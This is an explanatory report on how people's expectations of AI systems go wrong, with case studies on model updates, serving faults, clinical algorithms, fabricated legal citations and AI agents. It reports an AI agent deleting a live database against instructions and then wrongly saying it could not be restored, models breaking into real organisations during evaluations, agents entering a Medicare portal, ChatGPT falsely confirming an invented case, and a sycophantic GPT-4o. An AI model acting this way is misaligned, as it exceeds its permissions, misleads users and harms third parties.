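To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game with an AI called Marvin. In each of 150 rounds, Marvin labelled an object as defective or not. A player earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and could instead have the right answer computed for no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and players could learn from their results which kind of object it got wrong, such as blue squares.

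After 75 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. These players did better than before. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. These players earned less than those whose Marvin never improved, but their results recovered as they learned the new pattern.

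The game's payments made this result likely. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong could earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, such a player would gain only 15 cents from the update, less than the penalty for accepting one wrong judgement. With a larger improvement or a smaller penalty, players might have earned more even after an incompatible update. On the other hand, players learned the result of every decision immediately, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient returns.

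Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility on real data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. The second was always better at telling cases apart, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a simple statistical model of hospital deaths, where the second version got wrong 60% of the cases the first had got right. This share would probably be smaller if the first model were much better.

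Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training:

*L*ᶜ = *L* + *λD*,

where *L* is the usual measure of error, *D* is the new model's error on examples the old model got right, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. In the experiments, moderate penalties made updates more compatible at little cost in accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy noticeably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method to individual users, so that an update can preserve what matters to each of them. Neither approach helps if the developer's tests don't include the behaviour that users depend on.

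### A more agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used ChatGPT. No launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI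 put more weight on the users' response and released the update.

The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so a sycophantic model can score well both on this reward and on the developers' tests of user satisfaction. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's earlier explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

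The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes complaints users made before OpenAI withdrew the update. In one exchange, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

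In less than a week, ChatGPT users could have talked to three systems called GPT-4o: the earlier version, the updated one, and the updated one with different instructions. A regular user would have had some idea of how reliable the earlier version's praise was. In an invented example, the earlier version praises 80% of good business plans and 30% of bad ones, while the updated version praises 95% and 85%. If half of all plans are good, the chance that a praised plan is good falls from 73% to 53%. The same compliment could thus become almost useless as evidence of a good plan while sounding much as it had the week before.

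OpenAI may have reversed the change quickly largely because the flattery was so exaggerated. A smaller shift might have pleased the same test users without provoking complaints, and OpenAI had no measurement to detect one.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Answers can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

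Two more faults followed. A wrong setting introduced on 25 August sometimes gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a piece of code might contain an obvious error. At about the same time, new code for selecting words exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates the program for Anthropic's chips. The model could then lose the word with the highest probability.

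Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It deployed a fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, but the fix did not reach every platform until mid-September. Simon Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) recorded a notice about the Sonnet 4 fault on 9 September. Anthropic published its full explanation on 17 September.

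Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. These did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault could make an answer worse without lowering a benchmark score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

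Users would have struggled to work out what was happening, even by comparing their experiences. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. One programmer could therefore get an afternoon of poor responses while a colleague with the same model and subscription noticed nothing. The compiler fault was even less consistent, since the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

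Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers. Users could not tell deliberate cuts from faults by reading Claude's answers. Someone who noticed the decline and concluded that the company was saving money would have blamed the wrong cause.

Anthropic's engineers had also been wrong about their own software. In December 2024 they found that the most probable word sometimes disappeared under one setting, and they added a workaround. In August they traced the problem to calculations done at different levels of precision, fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding the deeper compiler fault, so while it was in place, everything they saw fit their belief that precision was the whole problem.

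### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed in the spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
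| New instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

*Changes behind the decline in Claude Code's quality in 2026.*

Anthropic did tell users about the first change, in a message inside the product. When people complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but most users left it on medium. Some may have been content with faster answers, and others may not have connected the setting with their poor results.

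The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion continued at every later turn, and Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic did not catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or use by its own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took over a week.

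Weeks of internal testing also found no harm from the instruction to keep replies short. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. An individual user would be unlikely to detect a drop that small. If the success rate had fallen from 90% to 87%, she would need to try about 1,800 tasks on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

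Users could still notice the larger failures, and Anthropic credits those who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. But users disagreed about the cause. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) claims that users assumed the problem was their own, while Fortune (2026) found others who blamed the product and felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Both reactions are understandable, because the symptoms depended on which weeks a person used Claude Code, which effort setting they had and whether they left sessions idle.

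These histories come from the companies responsible, which chose what to disclose. They also exist only because enough people noticed a problem, so they can't show how many changes go unnoticed. In the 2025 and 2026 episodes, Anthropic took weeks to reach a diagnosis even with complaints from many users. A user who had stopped checking after a long run of good answers would have been even less likely to detect the problem.

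### When the system seems to have changed but the model has not

People can also make the opposite mistake and see a lasting change in a model that has stayed the same. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) discusses companion chatbots. After months of conversation, one may mention a user's worries, share her jokes and match her tone. She may conclude that knowing her has changed it, much as a friendship changes a person.

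Fabes and colleagues distinguish "constitutive" change, which alters the thing that does the processing, from "configurative" change, which alters something outside it that someone can edit or delete. A conversation with a friend leaves traces in the friend's brain, but a conversation with an ordinary companion chatbot doesn't change the model's weights, which all users of that model share. Instead, software outside the model saves the conversation or a summary of it and supplies this text along with the user's new message, and the model generates its reply from both. Even a "good morning" that the user didn't prompt usually comes from a timer that triggers the model to write a greeting.

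Fabes and colleagues imagine a user who opens a second session with the same chatbot, with the same name and personality but without the saved history. They predict that the user will feel they are in a relationship with someone else. The weights are identical in both sessions, so the difference would have to come from the history. They have not run this experiment, and they acknowledge that little research has directly tested their ideas, or whether users distinguish the two kinds of change at all.

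A user who says that her companion has changed is right about its replies, and also about the system if that includes its saved notes. Her belief becomes a mismatch only when it leads to a wrong prediction. For example, she might expect the companion to stay the same after she deletes its notes, or expect its familiarity with her to carry over to a new account. Fabes and colleagues worry more that she will take its adaptation as evidence that it cares about her. Testing its replies could not by itself settle whether it does.

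Conversations usually don't change a model's weights, but there are exceptions. Developers can train a small set of additional weights for each user, and researchers have begun to test models that update their weights from their own conversations. Fabes and colleagues note that such methods are rare in deployed products and can damage a model's existing knowledge.

The same confusion can arise at work. Suppose the charity analyst repeatedly asks for recommendations at the top of each summary, and the software saves this as a preference. The assistant then starts putting them there without being asked, and she wrongly concludes that it has become better at finding them. The saved preference has changed only the layout. The assistant still receives only ten pages, so it still can't see a recommendation on page 40.

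## Cases in which the mismatch lasted until something failed

The GPT-4o update and the faults on Anthropic's servers made reasonable expectations wrong. In the cases below, people's expectations seem to have been wrong from the start, and some lasted for years.

In each case, the people involved may instead have known the risk and been careless or short of time. People with a wrong mental model need to learn how the system works, but those who already know the risk need time to check or a stronger reason to do so.

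### A measure of medical need that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, they use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

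The hospital used the score as a measure of medical need, and the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. But its developer had trained it to predict what a patient's care would cost. Care for sick people usually costs more, though the cost also depends on how much care a person manages to get.

| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
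| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |

*Illness, care and scores at the hospital, 2013 to 2015.*

Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. The two groups' average scores were therefore almost the same.

Anyone who checked the score against costs would have found that it worked. Obermeyer and colleagues call a score *R* unbiased for an outcome *Y* if

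E[*Y* | *R*, White] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black],

which means that White and Black patients with the same score have the same average outcome. The score came close to passing this test when *Y* was cost. When *Y* was health, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

A doctor would have had trouble seeing this gap in her own practice, because the patients with high scores really were ill. Suppose she had 60 patients above the threshold, 11 of them Black, and the standard deviation of the number of illnesses per patient was 2.5. The standard error of the difference in average illnesses between the Black patients and the others would be about 0.8, so a gap of one illness could easily be chance. She would also have had no particular reason to compare the patients above the threshold with the Black patients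 just below it, who were missing out.

Nobody has established how long hospitals relied on the score in this way. The patient records run from 2013 to 2015 and the study appeared in October 2019, so the gap went unreported for at least four years. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose it because they had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers seldom get for a commercial product. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

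The study shows what the algorithm did much more clearly than what its users believed, because Obermeyer and colleagues analysed records and did not interview users. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could be due to undertreatment, but this is an interpretation made years later. For its article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Scientific American asked eight of the largest US health insurers about the results, and all of them declined to comment.

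The algorithm's developers certainly knew that it predicted cost, because they had chosen that target. Health systems also hope to save money with these programmes, so a buyer could have known about the target and been content with it. But a buyer could have known this without knowing that cost understates how ill Black patients are. The mismatch probably lay in the assumption that cost reflected need equally well for everyone. Someone who assumed this could have read the product's description carefully and still been wrong about which patients the algorithm would miss.

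### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released a model that gave each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updated it about every 15 minutes. If the score passed a threshold, the software alerted staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model to detect sepsis early. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for telling patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't.

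The model had learned from cases in which clinicians had already recognised sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had taken its cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had started treating her.

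To someone watching the alerts, this would have looked like success. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the model's performance in 77,582 hospital stays, counting different sets of its predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
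| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

*Performance of Epic's first sepsis model at the University of Michigan, 2018 to 2020.*

In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. These orders were signs that staff already suspected sepsis, and the model did well while it could use them.

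Another cause of the decline is that a patient's record contains less information early in a stay, which makes any prediction harder. Kamran and colleagues compared Epic's model with a simple one that ignored clinicians' orders. The simple model's AUC also fell, from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria were met to 0.51 before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47.

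The belief in an early warning lasted about three years before a large independent study contradicted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

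In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reported Epic's objection that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and had not tuned the model to the hospital, as a customer should. Epic added that in real use the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed.

The point about the threshold fairly answers the complaint about false alarms, but changing the threshold can't improve the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more than 67% of cases. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. A hospital that wanted early warnings could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion from an accurate Epic figure.

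Later evidence is mixed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, although results varied greatly between hospitals. But MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system, reported that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff had access to the warnings. An alert can help by prompting a busy team to act, even if it adds little to what they already suspect.

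Epic has since replaced the model. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company said it had begun work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, and had adopted an international definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits and stays in four health systems. It corrects most of the original fault, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, or 0.80 to 0.90 counting only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis.

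False alarms remain common. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. That threshold was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a nurse who moved between the two would have to relearn what a score of 30 meant. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

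Carelessness may explain some of this history. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients, and hospital managers presumably know that a supplier's figures need checking. Nurses and doctors may have had more accurate expectations than the managers. Only about one in eight patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, and many staff probably learned to ignore the alerts. Staff weren't asked about this in any of these studies. But even a careful manager who watched the alerts for a month would have seen the model flag most patients with sepsis, but not how many of them doctors had already found.

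### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury. In March 2023, his lawyers filed a brief that cited several court decisions that did not exist. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research, had gotten them from ChatGPT. He told the court that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine and had never imagined it could make up cases. The version he used had no collection of judgments to search and instead generated text that resembled legal citations, with plausible parties, courts and dates.

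The format and confident wording of ChatGPT's answers agreed with the lawyer's belief. He asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. When he couldn't find that case elsewhere, he thought it might be unpublished or hard to get, which was plausible because his firm's research service didn't cover all federal decisions. He had evidence that the case was invented but blamed the database, which makes this a clear example of a discounted error.

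The airline's lawyers reported within two weeks that they could not find the decisions. The court then ordered copies. Schwartz's side submitted texts that ChatGPT had written in April and admitted what had happened only in late May, almost three months after the brief. In June, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had consciously avoided facts that pointed to the truth. Both explanations therefore apply. Schwartz's mental model seems to have been wrong when he did the research, but after the airline's reply he had good reason to doubt it and didn't check properly.

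Newspapers around the world covered the case. The programmer Simon Willison hoped the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but later called that hope naive (Willison, 2025). Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions on AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. It had 116 entries in May 2025 and 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor. Since late December, it has grown by about five cases a day.

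Many of the people in the database may never have heard of *Mata*. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counted 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. These 582 decisions make up about 39% of the US total, and most of the rest presumably concern people who represented themselves. More people also use AI for legal work now. If ten times as many people use it and the share who fail to check falls by half, the number of bad filings still rises fivefold.

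Fame is a weaker explanation for the growth among lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. One possible reason is that lawyers learned too narrow a lesson. Someone who concludes that ChatGPT invents cases may switch to a specialised research tool that looks up real documents before it answers. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Magesh and colleagues (2025) that found these tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. At those rates, a lawyer who asked ten independent questions would have an 84% to 98% chance of getting at least one such answer.

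A citation can be wrong even if the case exists. Charlotin's categories also include false quotations from real cases, misrepresentations of what a case decided, and citations of decisions that have since been overturned. A lawyer who has learned only to check that each case exists will take these citations to be correct.

Lawyers may also conclude from experience that checking is unnecessary. If judges and opponents notice few false citations, a lawyer can file many briefs without a complaint and decide that her research is sound, even though nobody has looked up most of her citations.

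For lawyers, though, carelessness has become a better explanation with each year since *Mata*. A lawyer who has taken a training course on invented citations can't easily claim that she thought ChatGPT was a search engine. Legal research takes a long time, and a risk that seems small may look worth taking just before a deadline. The penalties can be severe. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes a case in Alabama in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. But a lawyer who believes she won't be caught has little reason to consider the penalty.

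We can't tell from the decisions alone how many cases each explanation accounts for. Lawyers describe their beliefs only after someone has caught them, when they have a strong interest in making a good impression on the judge. Both explanations can also apply to the same lawyer. She may know that AI invents citations and still expect the six in front of her to be real, because they look right and the previous hundred caused no trouble.

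### Agents with access to real systems

An AI agent carries out a task by operating other software, so a wrong expectation can lead to an action before the user has read an answer. Shome, Krishnan and Das (*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Most of them often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before. In one-hour sessions, each person attempted two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides for a talk, and described aloud what they thought was happening.

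Shome and colleagues found that participants formed their mental models mainly by reacting to outcomes, because the products gave few clear signs of what they could do. Seeing the outcomes corrected some expectations that were too low. One participant had planned to supply source material for the slides, then discovered that the agent did the research itself. Other outcomes were easy to misread. When Operator prompted people to take over its browser and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. One complained that it was "throwing the job back at me".

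At least 14 of the 31 participants ran into an operational error. Websites that block automated visitors often stopped Operator, which then generally froze without an error message. Many participants did not realise anything had gone wrong. Those who noticed the lack of progress blamed incompatible websites, the security settings on their own computers or their own mistakes. One participant, who hadn't realised that the agent was failing, suggested that the reason might be "my own ignorance". Participants also stayed generous towards the agents when tasks failed, perhaps because the technology was new to them.

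The participants were watching the agent and talking about it, and an interviewer regularly asked what they thought it was doing, so the study is good evidence that people can miss or misattribute an agent's failures while paying attention. It doesn't show how long the mistakes would have lasted, because nobody used an agent for more than an hour. Experienced users might also recognise a frozen browser at once.

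In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, lost a live database while building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission and expected this instruction to protect his data. The agent nevertheless deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The instruction was text for the language model to follow, and nothing else in the software kept the agent away from the live data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

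For most of the project, Lemkin had some reason to trust the agent, because it was producing an application that ran. As long as the agent happened to follow an instruction, he couldn't tell from the result whether the software enforced it. He believed for a little over a week that it did, until the deletion showed otherwise. The agent then gave him a second wrong expectation about the product by telling him that the data could not be restored. He corrected this one by trying to restore the data, which worked.

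The rival explanation is strong here. Before the deletion, Lemkin had already complained that the agent made changes he hadn't asked for and invented data. He therefore knew that it sometimes ignored instructions, and he carried on, partly because he was trying out the product in public. But he seems not to have expected how much the agent could delete by ignoring a single instruction.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic's staff had believed the evaluations were isolated from the outside world, but some were wrongly configured. The earliest dated from April, so the belief may have lasted almost four months. Attacks on a practice target and on a real organisation can produce similar test results, which may be why the results didn't immediately reveal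 the error.

In this case, the wrong belief was about where the model was running, so understanding the model itself accurately would not have corrected it. Anthropic's staff knew that such evaluations are dangerous without isolation, which is the reason for isolating them. A configuration mistake therefore looks more like a failure to check than ignorance of the risk. The two are hard to separate, however, because people seldom check something they are sure of.

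In June 2026, OpenAI's agents entered an online portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The company learned of this in August, so for about two months, anyone at OpenAI who believed the agents had stayed where they were supposed to be would have known of no incident that contradicted that belief. The delay doesn't show whether staff had overestimated the agents' restraint or had not examined the records in time. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government sites.

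### What the known cases leave out

These cases are known because something exposed them, so they can't show how common undetected mismatches are. The 2,184 cases in Charlotin's database would imply about 4,400 filings with AI-generated falsehoods if courts notice half of such filings, and about 218,000 if they notice 1%. Charlotin says the database does not track all fake citations.

The count isn't even a minimum for the number of wrong mental models, because some of the people in the database knew the risk and took it. Its growth may also come partly from a rise in *s*, because judges and opposing lawyers now know that citations may be invented and probably check for this more often than they did in 2023.

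Some kinds of mismatch are also much more likely to surface than others. A lawyer's opponent has a motive to look up her citations, and the court publishes its decision. Lemkin could see that his data was gone. The bias in the health-risk score came out only because researchers obtained records that connected scores with illnesses. The charity analyst has no opponent, her work has no published outcome, and nobody is likely to compare her summaries with the original reports. A list of known cases would therefore look much the same whether mismatches in work like hers were rarer than in court filings or far more common.

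The durations are biased too. Researchers can measure how long a mismatch lasted only after it ends, so the longest ones may still be missing. The list also leaves out the many wrong expectations that users correct within minutes, and those that never do any harm.

| Case | What people believed | What the system did | Why the evidence agreed | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
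| Health-risk score | It measured medical need | Predicted the cost of care | High scorers were ill, and costs matched the scores | At least 4 years | Researchers compared scores with health records |
| Epic's first sepsis alert | It gave early warning | Relied partly on signs that staff already suspected sepsis | It flagged most sepsis patients at some point in their stay | About 3 years | Researchers excluded scores from after staff had acted |
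| *Mata v. Avianca* | ChatGPT searched real cases | Generated text that resembled citations | The format was right, and ChatGPT confirmed a case | Almost 3 months | The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases |
| Replit deletion | An instruction would protect the data | Deleted the live database | The agent had produced a working application | Just over a week | The data disappeared |
| Anthropic's evaluations | The tests were isolated | Broke into three real organisations | Real and practice targets can give similar results | Up to 4 months | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July 2026 |
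| OpenAI's agents | They had stayed within bounds (inferred) | Entered a Medicare portal | The company knew of no incident | About 2 months | OpenAI learned of it in August 2026 |

*Six cases in which a wrong expectation lasted until a failure or an investigation exposed it.*
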